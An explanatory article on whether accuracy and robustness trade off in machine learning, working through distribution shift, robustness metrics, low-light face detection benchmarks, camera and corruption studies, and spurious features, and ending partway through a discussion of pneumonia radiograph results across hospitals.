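# The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in machine learning models

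## What are accuracy and robustness, and what would a trade-off between them be?

A machine learning model learns a task from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, a face detector classifies photographs as showing a face or not, after training on thousands that people have marked "face" or "no face". Accuracy is the share of photographs it classifies correctly. Robustness is, roughly, how well it keeps working when conditions change, such as when the sun sets, somebody fits a cheaper camera, or a shop moves the camera from the door to the car park. The worry about a trade-off is that improving one makes the other worse, so that a detector tuned closely to one camera is more accurate on that camera than a more general detector, but less accurate elsewhere. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what "robust" and "trade-off" mean.

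### Training, testing and two kinds of accuracy

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes how developers usually divide their marked examples at random into training, validation and test data. An algorithm uses the training data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the average error on these examples is low. This ordinary kind of training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Developers use the validation data to settle choices such as how fast the algorithm should adjust the parameters. They hold back the test data until the end, because a model can do well on its training photographs by memorising them, and only fresh photographs show whether it has learned anything more general.

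The test photographs came from the same pile as the training photographs, so the test score estimates accuracy only on new examples from the same source. Accuracy on such examples is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy, where "distribution" means which examples appear and how often. Accuracy on examples from a different setting than the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

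Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured both in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying such differences, using photographs from motion-activated cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The model had to name the animal in each picture, or report that there was none, with 182 possible answers. It trained on 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras. The ID test used 8,154 photographs that the same cameras took on other days, and the OOD test used 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras not used in training. Average accuracy fell from 75.7% on the familiar cameras to 71.6% on the new ones. Koh and colleagues preferred macro F1, which measures how many of the model's identifications of each species are correct and how many of that species' real appearances it finds, then gives rare and common species equal weight. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. About a third of all the photographs are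 empty, so a model can get much worse at identifying rare animals while its average accuracy barely changes.

Few developers train a model from scratch. The network in the camera-trap experiment was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of many kinds of objects, and then on camera-trap pictures. The first step, training on a large, general collection, is called pretraining. The second, further training on data from one task or setting, is called fine-tuning. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) follows the same two steps with versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images to their captions, and reports ID and OOD accuracy after fine-tuning. In such studies, "in-distribution" refers to the fine-tuning data. The label is a little loose, because a broad pretraining collection may well have contained kinds of pictures that the fine-tuning data lack, such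 as night photographs or pictures from other places.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Write x for the input (the photograph) and y for the right answer. The probability of meeting a given pair splits up in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often each photograph appears, p(y | x) is the chance of each answer given the photograph, p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(x | y) is the chance of each photograph given the answer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which of these terms changes, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives nearly the same list.

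In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, a face detector trained on daytime pictures might be used at night, when the pictures are darker and grainier but what counts as a face has not changed.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each answer is, while faces look the same as before. Moving the camera from a busy entrance to a quiet corridor can cause it, for example. Label shift can change accuracy even if the detector behaves exactly as before. If the detector catches 90% of faces and is right on 99% of empty frames, its accuracy is 94.5% when half the frames contain a face and about 98.6% when one in twenty does. A similar change affected the camera traps, where the same models scored 62.7% on one group of unseen cameras and 71.6% on another. Koh and colleagues note that this was partly because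 the first group had taken fewer empty pictures.

In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. If one customer wants the detector to count faces on advertising posters and the next doesn't, an answer that was correct for the first is an error for the second. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, on the grounds that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer.

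In practice, several kinds of change usually occur together. Light, angle and vegetation differ from one camera trap to the next, and so do the animals that live nearby. Labelling varies too. Some ecologists put the animal's name on every picture in a burst, including the dark or empty ones, while others label frame by frame. This difference in labelling is a small example of concept shift, but it can't explain the drop in performance on new cameras, because Koh and colleagues report that this noise is equally present in both tests.

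Across these kinds, the new setting is sometimes absent from the training data, like the 48 new cameras. In other cases, called subpopulation shift, every setting was in the training data and only the proportions change, for example when a detector trained on mostly daytime pictures and a few night ones is used at night. Researchers studying subpopulation shift typically look at the group on which the model does worst.

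### What "robust" can mean

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that robustness is ill-defined. The international standards define it as the degree to which an AI system can maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances" (reproduced in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, 2024). No detector could fully meet that definition if it were taken literally, if only because of concept shift. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) uses the more modest wording "under specified changes", which covers lighting and sensor noise as well as deliberate attacks on the model, which are studied in a separate literature.

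The vagueness matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for this. They want anyone who uses the word "robustness" to state what must stay stable and against which changes. Freiesleben and Grote ask for slightly more: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain (the range of changes under consideration) and a tolerance (how much the target may change). For a face detector, the requirement might be that accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points as the lighting goes from noon to a street-lit night. Unlike "the detector is robust", this is specific enough to test.

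Even once these details are specified, there is more than one way to measure robustness. Three hypothetical face detectors illustrate this. A and B were trained by different methods, both only on daytime photographs, so day is the in-distribution (ID) setting and night is the out-of-distribution (OOD) setting for each. C is broken and answers "no face" to every photograph. Half the photographs in each test set contain a face.

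| Detector | Day (ID accuracy) | Night (OOD accuracy) | Drop | Worst-setting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 38 points | 60% |
| B | 93% | 88% | 5 points | 88% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |

Detector B beats detector A on OOD accuracy, on the drop and on accuracy in the worst setting, so the choice of measure doesn't change how those two rank. It does matter for detector C, which has the best drop in the table, zero, because its accuracy was already too low to fall further. A small drop is therefore a good result only when the starting accuracy was good.

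Nor is this just a trick with a broken machine. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. They would call the model with the five-point drop more robust. Yet the other model is more accurate on both tests, and a buyer who cared only about right answers would take it without hesitation. Somebody who measures robustness by the drop will see a trade-off between these two models, and somebody who measures it by OOD accuracy will see none. (Taori and colleagues' own answer is effective robustness, which compares a model's OOD accuracy with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect.)

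The same split showed up in real networks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. It compared AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with later ones such as ResNet-50. On undamaged pictures, the error rate fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50. For damaged pictures, the paper added up each network's errors over the five severities, divided the total by AlexNet's, and averaged the results over the kinds of damage. On this scale AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. ResNet-50 therefore made considerably fewer errors on damaged pictures, but mainly because it was more accurate in general. When the paper first subtracted each network's error on undamaged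 pictures, to isolate the deterioration, the improvement disappeared, and the paper's plot suggests a slight decline.

Worst-setting accuracy depends on which settings someone chose to list. If "heavy rain" were added to the table, B's worst-setting accuracy might fall below 88%. When the settings are groups of examples within one dataset, the usual term is worst-group accuracy, and it can be far below the average. On a dataset of online comments, Koh and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at spotting toxic comments was 92.2% on average but 56.0% for the demographic group on which it did worst.

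Part of a drop in accuracy may come from the new test being harder. If a detector trained on plenty of night photographs could reach only 90% at night, then 30 of A's 38 lost points come from the mismatch between training and use, and the other 8 come from night photographs being harder. Koh and colleagues raise this concern about models that find the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs, because densely planted fields are harder for any model. They therefore keep the test pictures fixed and change the training data. A model trained without the test countries scored 49.6%, and one whose training mixture included pictures from those countries scored 63.3% on the same test. That gap of 13.7 points is a fairer measure of the shift than a comparison of two different tests. It also takes more work, since somebody has to label pictures from the new setting, and for the camera traps Koh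 and colleagues compared two different tests instead. They argued that a random split of so many cameras should make the tests about equally hard, which seems reasonable, though they did not check it.

### Three claims behind the word "trade-off"

People who say that accuracy trades off against robustness may mean quite different things. Below, robustness means accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data unless otherwise noted.

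**The across-models claim** is that, among existing models, those with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Researchers can check this by running many models on the same ID and OOD tests and seeing whether OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Taori and colleagues did this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Because the models in such a collection also differ in size, training data, age and other ways, the comparison can show how the two accuracies are correlated but not how changing a particular model would affect them.

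**The intervention claim** concerns one particular model: a given change to it, such as further training on a single camera, raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, or the reverse. Testing this requires a before-and-after comparison with everything else held fixed, repeated several times because training involves chance. In the camera-trap experiment, Koh and colleagues also tried CORAL, a training method that penalises a model when its internal representation of the pictures differs from camera to camera. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 43.5 on familiar cameras and rose from 31.0 to 32.8 on new ones, which fits the claim. But there were only three runs, and the CORAL scores on familiar cameras had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as large as the drop. The CORAL runs also gave every camera equal weight in training, which ordinary training does not, so two things had changed at once. Koh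 and colleagues did not count the result as an improvement, and the evidence is too weak to count it as a trade-off either.

The across-models claim can be false while the intervention claim is true. For example, ten detectors might rank in the same order by day and by night. If fine-tuning on daytime pictures raises each detector's daytime accuracy by one point and lowers its nighttime accuracy by three, every detector has made the trade, but the ones that are better by day are still better by night.

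**The impossibility claim**, that no possible model is best at both, is much stronger. Testing cannot establish it, because an untested model could be best at both, which would refute it. Proving it requires a mathematical argument about two stated distributions and a stated class of models.

For concept shift, such an argument is easy to find. Suppose the poster pictures, on which the two customers disagree, make up 10% of the photographs at both sites. Any answer the detector gives on a poster picture is right for one customer and wrong for the other, so its two accuracies add up to at most 190%. If it is always right for one customer, its accuracy for the other is at most 90%. Even this proof assumes that the detector can't tell whose camera took the photograph. With that information, a single model can satisfy both customers.

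Covariate shift is different, because if every photograph has one right answer, by day and by night, a detector that always gave the right answer would be best at both. Any impossibility must then have another cause, such as a model too small to handle both kinds of picture or training data with no night pictures. On the datasets where Koh and colleagues could run experiments with mixed training data, one model did well in both the old setting and the new one. This doesn't quite refute the impossibility claim, because a model specialized for one setting might still have beaten it there, but it makes it hard to argue that the usual losses are unavoidable in principle. Developers of a detector for an unknown future camera, however, have no pictures from that camera to add to the training data.

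The Pareto frontier, an idea common in economics and engineering, falls between the intervention claim and the impossibility claim. It is the set of models for which no available alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other. If A and B are the only working detectors for sale, both are on the frontier, and a buyer who chooses B over A gives up five points of accuracy by day to gain 28 by night. A detector with 92% by day and 85% by night would not be on the frontier, since B is better at both. The frontier can change when new models become available. If someone released a detector with 97% by day and 90% by night, B would drop off the frontier, and A would remain only because it is one point more accurate by day. A new detector with 99% and 90% would displace both. Buyers choosing between A and B do face a trade-off, but that is not evidence that a better detector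 could not exist.

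## What happens to a face detector when the camera or the lighting changes?

The detectors in the previous section only had to output "face" or "no face". Real detectors also have to locate the faces, so for each photograph they output a list of boxes, each with a confidence score that it contains a face. Because a photograph may need a hundred boxes or none, the share of photographs classified correctly can't measure accuracy here. Researchers use average precision (AP) instead.

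### How average precision works

Researchers check a face detector's boxes against boxes that people have drawn around every face in the test photographs. They compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. On WIDER FACE, the most widely used collection of face photographs, a detector's box is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, according to *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Object Detection* (2019). A box below the threshold is a false alarm, and a face without a matching box is a miss.

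The boxes then go in order of confidence, highest first. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all faces found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose there are four faces and the detector outputs five boxes, which in order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. It finds the first face at a precision of 1/1, the second at 2/2 and the third at 3/4. It never finds the fourth, which therefore adds nothing:

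AP = ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · ¾ + ¼ · 0 ≈ 0.69, or 69%

A detector's AP can fall because it misses faces or because it assigns high confidence scores to things that aren't faces. Many papers report mAP, the mean of AP over all object classes, which equals AP when faces are the only class.

A detector's score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. In a 2018 competition on the hardest part of WIDER FACE, the organisers averaged AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and *WIDER Face and Pedestrian Challenge 2018* (2019) reports a winning score of 55.82%. Detectors from the same year scored about 90% on those photographs at a threshold of 0.5. A strict threshold lowers scores most for small faces. If the detector's box is two pixels too low and two too far right, the IoU is 0.92 for a face 100 pixels square but 0.47 for a face 10 pixels square, which counts as a miss even at 0.5.

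### Detectors from normal light, tested in the dark

For *WIDER FACE* (2015), Yang, Luo and colleagues gathered 32,203 photographs of 60 kinds of event through web searches and marked 393,703 faces in them. They defined easy, medium and hard subsets by the share of faces a general-purpose object finder could locate (92%, 76% and 34%). None of the four face detectors they tried reached 30% average precision on the hard subset. *DSFD* (2018) reported that the Dual Shot Face Detector scored 90.4% on the same subset.

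Most WIDER FACE photographs were taken in normal light. To test detectors in low light, Yang, Yuan and colleagues built the DARK FACE dataset, presented in *Advancing Image Understanding in Poor Visibility Environments* (2019). It contains 10,000 photographs they took at night on busy streets around Beijing with two models of Sony camera. They released 6,000 for training, with 43,849 marked faces, and withheld the other 4,000 for an official test.

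Liang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent Exposure Generation for Low-Light Face Detection*, tested DSFD, PyramidBox and S³FD, three detectors that other researchers had trained on WIDER FACE. They randomly held out 1,000 of the released DARK FACE night photographs and tested each detector on them before and after fine-tuning it on dark photographs. For the original detectors, average precision (AP) on WIDER FACE is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and AP on DARK FACE is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

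| Detector | WIDER FACE, hard subset | DARK FACE, before fine-tuning | DARK FACE, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSFD | 90.4% | 32.69% | 71.42% |
| PyramidBox | 88.9% | 31.00% | 72.48% |
| S³FD | 85.9% | 26.58% | 54.99% |

The WIDER FACE scores come from other papers: *DSFD*, *S³FD* (2017) and, for PyramidBox, *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022). Liang and colleagues used public versions of the detectors built on VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, which may not exactly match the versions behind those scores.

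### Why other papers report different baselines

The 32.69% score for DSFD is about twice what other researchers found. *HLA-Face* (Wang, Yang and Liu, 2021) reports 16.1% for DSFD and 12.5% for PyramidBox. Even after fine-tuning on labelled dark photographs, DSFD reached only 46.0%. Wang, Yang and Liu used the 4,000 official test photographs instead of a sample from the released ones. Liang and colleagues quote 15.3% for DSFD in their introduction, and explain that earlier scores on DARK FACE came from the withheld photographs.

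The difficulty of the official photographs is probably not the main reason the scores differ. When a program called LIME brightens the photographs before detection, DSFD scores 40.7% on the official photographs in Wang and colleagues' test and about 37.8% in Liang and colleagues' test. If the official photographs were much harder, DSFD should not score higher on them. The teams also prepared the photographs differently. Liang and colleagues rescaled each one to a standard size, which changes how large the small faces appear, while Wang and colleagues followed DSFD's original procedure of examining each photograph at several sizes. Neither paper tests how much this matters. The gap between the fine-tuned scores (71.42% and 46.0%) may also be partly due to the random split of the released photographs, which can put pictures of the same street in both the training and the test data.

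Later papers run the test in still more ways. *FRBNet* (2025) uses 3,600 photographs for training and 1,200 for testing. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) sets the IoU threshold at 0.6 and trains its detector, YOLOv5, from scratch. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) uses YOLOv8 and three thresholds, and finds that AP drops substantially for every method at the strictest, 0.7. DARK FACE scores are therefore comparable only within one paper or between papers that ran the test the same way.

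*TSCnet* (2025) comes closest to the older experiments. It ran DSFD on brightened DARK FACE photographs, and the best of its brightening methods gave an AP of 39.4%, roughly what Wang and colleagues got from brightening four years earlier. But DSFD dates from 2018, so this is weak evidence about how well a detector designed today would perform.

### How much of the drop comes from the mismatch

DSFD fell from 90.4% to 32.69% partly because the dark photographs are harder for any detector. Liang and colleagues say that some of the faces are hard to detect even by eye. Most of the faces are also tiny, covering fewer than 300 pixels, the area of a square about 17 pixels on a side.

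The datasets differ in more than lighting. Wang and colleagues point out that WIDER FACE includes ordinary photographs and even paintings, while DARK FACE consists of street views full of street lamps, headlights and illuminated signs. The annotators also followed different rules for partly hidden faces. In DARK FACE they drew a box around only the exposed skin, whereas in WIDER FACE they boxed the face and estimated how much of it was hidden. A detector that learned one rule can score lower under the other even if it finds faces just as well. This is another small case of concept shift, like the camera-trap labels.

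Fine-tuning helps to separate the loss caused by mismatched training data from the loss caused by harder images, as changing the training data did for Koh and colleagues' wheat fields. DSFD scored 57.7 points lower on DARK FACE than on the hard part of WIDER FACE, and fine-tuning recovered 38.7 of those points, or about two thirds. PyramidBox recovered 41.5 of the 57.9 points it lost, and S³FD, a smaller network, recovered 28.4 of 59.3. So for the two larger detectors, most of the loss came from training on photographs unlike the test images.

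Brightening the photographs can recover some of the points that fine-tuning did not. Liang and colleagues also built a system that produces several brighter versions of each photograph and is trained jointly with the detector. With DSFD as the detector, it reached 76.94%, compared with 71.42% for fine-tuning. *Striving for Faster and Better* (2025) likewise combined brightening with a fine-tuned DSFD and reports a gain of over 13.2% on its baseline.

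It is less clear how much of the mismatch comes from brightness. In Wang and colleagues' test, brightening the photographs with a method called MF raised DSFD's score from 16.1% to 41.4% without any change to the detector, close to the 46.0% it reached with fine-tuning. In Liang and colleagues' test, the same method added only about five points, while fine-tuning added 38.7. Three of the brightening methods that Wang and colleagues tried lowered DSFD's score below 16.1%, and one of them, SICE, cut it to 4.7% because it distorted the details.

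### Did the better detectors stay better?

The three detectors that Liang and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on WIDER FACE and on photographs taken in the dark: DSFD first, PyramidBox second and S³FD third. This is the opposite of what the across-models claim implies, which is that the detectors with the highest WIDER FACE scores would have the lowest scores in the dark. PyramidBox overtook DSFD only after fine-tuning, by about one point.

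This evidence is weak. Three detectors would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and DSFD's lead over PyramidBox in normal light depends on the underlying network DSFD uses. With a different network, DSFD scored 88.9% on the hard subset, the same as PyramidBox.

Wang and colleagues tested more detectors, and their results fit the pattern less well. Four of them also appear in the 2022 survey's list of WIDER FACE scores:

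| Detector | WIDER FACE, hard subset | DARK FACE, official test |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 91.8% | 8.6% |
| DSFD | 90.4% | 16.1% |
| SRN | 90.1% | 9.0% |
| PyramidBox | 88.9% | 12.5% |

RetinaFace is the best of the four in normal light but the worst in the dark, so the preserved ranking in the first table is not a general rule about face detectors. This does not prove a trade-off either, because the four are within three points of each other on WIDER FACE, and Wang and colleagues may have run a different version of RetinaFace from the one that scored 91.8%. The later experiments on hundreds of image classifiers are a much better test of whether rankings hold when conditions change.

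### Digital damage to ordinary photographs

DARK FACE changes the light, the scene and the size of the faces at once. A cleaner experiment starts with ordinary photographs and damages them in known ways. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues did this to 66,662 photographs from four collections, using the kinds of damage that Hendrycks and Dietterich devised for ImageNet. They ran more than five million pictures through three academic detectors (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face) and three commercial ones from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

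The faces in the collections were not labelled, so Dooley and colleagues treated each detector's output on the undamaged photograph as correct and compared its output on the damaged version against it, using AP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Robustness here therefore means consistency, so a detector loses points if it finds a face only in the damaged photograph, but not if it misses the same face in both.

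Which damage was worst depended on the photographs:

- On Adience, a collection of cropped faces, five of the six detectors did worst with added noise. Google's did worst with snow.
- On single frames from videos of actors (the Casual Conversations Dataset) and on whole scenes with people in them (MIAP), all six did worst with zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject.
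- On UTKFace, which mostly shows one person per picture, four did worst when the damage stretched and warped the image. TinaFace and YOLO5Face had particular trouble with noise.

Outside the video frames, changing the brightness usually did the least harm. This doesn't contradict the DARK FACE results, because changing the brightness of a finished picture with a program affects it much less than a shortage of light does. At night the camera records less information, and what it records is noisy.

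The detectors' output changed more for the oldest group than for middle-aged people in every comparison. It changed more for people whom annotators perceived as masculine in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, and more for people they perceived as feminine in four. Only the video frames had labels for skin type and lighting. On those frames, every detector was less consistent on darker skin, and all except YOLO5Face were less consistent in dim light. The gap between skin types disappeared in the dim videos.

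Dooley and colleagues don't claim to know the causes. They guess that the gender result arises because hair makes the whole head take up more of the picture, but they had no data to check this. The commercial services were more consistent overall than the academic detectors, although one academic detector, MogFace, beat all three services on UTKFace. Neither type had clearly smaller gaps between groups. They ran the commercial services before MogFace came out in late 2021, so the results describe those products as they were then.

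### A real camera and real lamps

Digital damage is easy to control but only imitates what a camera does. To get the same control with a real camera, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 photographs of ordinary objects on a screen in a completely dark room and photographed the screen. For each object, they varied the sensor's sensitivity to light, the shutter speed and the size of the lens opening, and switched two ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 pictures of the same objects under different camera settings and lighting. Models have to name the object and are scored on accuracy.

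| Model | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | Average over manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 54 points when the camera set exposure automatically, but by only six with the best manual setting. Baek and colleagues picked that setting by looking at the test results, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of manual control. But it shows that the model could still recognise most of the objects through this camera. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, whereas some of the pictures that worked best for the models were so pale that a person would have trouble making out the object.

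The lamps affected accuracy less than the camera settings did. Turning the lamps on or off changed ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.4 points under automatic exposure and by at most 11.7 points under a manual setting. These figures probably understate the effect of lighting in ordinary use, because the photographs were of a screen, which, unlike a face, gives off its own light. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen misses how light falls on solid objects.

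The larger and more accurate models generally held up better. DINOv2-g, a very large model pretrained on a broad collection of images, lost only about 10 points under automatic exposure. One exception is SwinV2-B, which beats EfficientNet-B3 on the original photographs but trails it slightly under automatic exposure.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on digitally altered pictures prepares a model for a real camera. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 using two strong methods for altering training pictures, AugMix and DeepAugment, on top of simpler colour changes. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on digitally damaged pictures but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on real camera pictures. A detector that does well on the kind of damage in Dooley and colleagues' benchmark may therefore have no advantage when the camera changes.

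### What does tuning for the dark cost in normal light?

Liang and colleagues report scores for their fine-tuned detectors only on dark images. PyramidBox gained 41 points on these images, but it may have lost accuracy on daytime ones. To find out whether fine-tuning caused such a loss, researchers would have to run the fine-tuned detectors on WIDER FACE again.

A face detector fine-tuned for a new camera or new lighting may lose some accuracy under the original conditions. *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Jung, Ju and colleagues, 2016) lists new sensors and new lighting conditions among the situations that cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier while training on new data. *Seeing Objects in dark with Continual Contrastive Learning* (2021) encountered this problem when adapting a general object detector to night pictures, and added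 a penalty during training to limit it. In *DARDA* (2024), a model that kept adjusting itself to damaged pictures during use lost up to 22% of its accuracy on undamaged ones. That experiment used small pictures of everyday objects and a method that learns without labels, so the figure can't be applied to fine-tuned face detectors.

Wang and colleagues found a hint that training for normal light can make a detector worse in the dark. DSFD scored 39.1% on dark photographs after they brightened them. When they gave the detector an extra training task that used only normal-light photographs, its score in the dark fell to 38.2%. They think the task made the detector focus more on normal light. When the task also included copies of those photographs with added noise and colour distortion, the score rose to 40.9%. The drop was less than one point, and they don't say whether performance in normal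 light improved, so the result shows at most one side of a trade-off.

The most direct measurement of the trade-off comes from ordinary objects rather than faces. When Baek and colleagues replaced half of ResNet-50's fine-tuning pictures with ones from their camera experiment, accuracy on new camera pictures rose from 49.6% to 55.8%, while accuracy on the original photographs barely changed, from 85.8% to 86.0%. Accuracy on the originals may have held up because they still made up the other half of the training pictures. When the researchers also added the simple and the strong digital alterations, accuracy on the originals fell slightly, to 84.0%, and accuracy on the camera pictures was 53.7%, below the 55.8% reached without those alterations.

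### Telling a live face from a photograph

A change of camera can raise error rates even more in face anti-spoofing, which means telling a live face from a printed photograph or a video on a screen. The usual measure is the half total error rate, the average of the share of fakes the system accepts and the share of real faces it rejects. Guessing gives about 50%. In tests from the 2010s, some systems trained on one dataset did little better than guessing on another, while others did clearly better. The worst systems had probably learned to recognise the particular cameras, printers and screens in their training data, which didn't help them detect fakes made with other equipment. These results don't indicate the error rates of current systems.

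## Why does training in one setting produce a model that depends on that setting?

The anti-spoofing systems probably relied on traces of particular equipment because those traces separated fakes from live faces in their training data. Ordinary training leads a model to use whatever lowers the error on its training examples. This explains much of why models lose accuracy when conditions change, but there is a second cause, underspecification, that works differently.

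### What ordinary training minimises

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) looks for the model h with the lowest value of

(1/n) · [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

where x₁ to xₙ are the training photographs, y₁ to yₙ are the right answers, and the loss is a number that measures how wrong each prediction is. The formula has no term for whether a pattern will still hold next year or at the next site. If faces in the training photographs usually appear in front of a glass door, a detector that gives some weight to the door will have a lower average loss than one that doesn't, as long as the door adds something to what the face itself shows.

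The face is a core feature, a property of the input whose relation to the right answer holds in every setting under consideration. The door is a spurious feature, one that helps prediction in the training setting but whose relation to the right answer disappears or reverses elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case a network that ignored the ink could not have been as accurate on those photographs. In use, though, the network would see lesions that nobody had marked yet.

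ERM also favours the settings that supply the most examples. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) expresses the overall error as an average of the errors on each subgroup, weighted by each subgroup's share of the data. If 95% of a detector's training photographs are from daytime and 5% are from night, a change that reduces daytime error by one percentage point lowers the overall error even if it raises night error by 18 points.

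### A regression with one lasting cue and one that may not last

A small regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class, shows how much a spurious feature can help and how much it can cost. Let y be the number to predict, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model sees two noisy measurements of it:

core feature: c = y + n₁

spurious feature: s = a·y + n₂

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of y and of each other. The number a depends on the setting and equals 1 in training.

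Take first a model that uses only the core feature and predicts u·c for some weight u. Its error on one example is y − u·c = (1 − u)·y − u·n₁, and the average of the square is

(1 − u)² + u²

This is lowest at u = ½, where it equals 0.50. Since a doesn't appear in the formula, the error is 0.50 in every setting.

Now let the model use both features. In training they are equally informative, so the best weights are equal, and the average squared error is

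(1 − 2u)² + 2u²

The error is lowest at u = ⅓, where it is 0.33. Two noisy measurements are better than one because their noise partly cancels. ERM therefore gives the model that uses both.

After training, the weights stay at ⅓ while a changes with the setting. The error becomes

[(2 − a)² + 2] / 9

| Setting | a | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
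| The cue weakens | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The cue vanishes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The cue reverses | −1 | 0.50 | 1.22 |

When the cue reverses, the two-feature model has a larger error than a model that ignores both measurements and always answers 0, which would have an error of 1.

The two models perform equally well when (2 − a)² = 2.5, which gives a ≈ 0.42 and a ≈ 3.58. Between these values, the two-feature model does better. At the upper value, the cue is so strong that the prediction overshoots. The cue can therefore lose more than half its strength before the model would have done better without it. Relying on the cue greatly increases error at a = −1 but reduces it at a = 0.5, and the training data can't show which of these conditions the model will face.

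In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version for linear regression with any number of core and spurious features. They also find such trade-offs in real data. In their set-up, each spurious feature is y plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between settings. According to their Theorem 1, adding a spurious feature to the model lowers the error in training and raises it in the new setting, provided the noise changes enough between the two.

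That proviso matters. If the regression above changes as in the theorem, with a fixed at 1 and the noise in s having standard deviation α, the error of the two-feature model is (2 + α²)/9. It passes 0.50 only when α is above about 1.58. With less noise than in training, the spurious feature helps more than before. So the theorem shows that a trade-off can arise in a very simple model, but not how often real changes are large enough to cause one. It also shows that a cue can do harm just by becoming less reliable, without vanishing or reversing.

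### A network that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something close to this in chest radiographs. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They fine-tuned the same kind of ImageNet-pretrained network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and held out the Indiana images from training.

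They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
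| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's images did worse on the other hospital's images than on its own. Each column compares the networks on the same images, as in the wheat experiment. On Mount Sinai's images, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 and the NIH network 0.695. The gap was smaller on NIH's images, where the NIH network scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network 0.717. Neither network did significantly worse on Indiana's images than on its own hospital's, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the margins of error there are wide.

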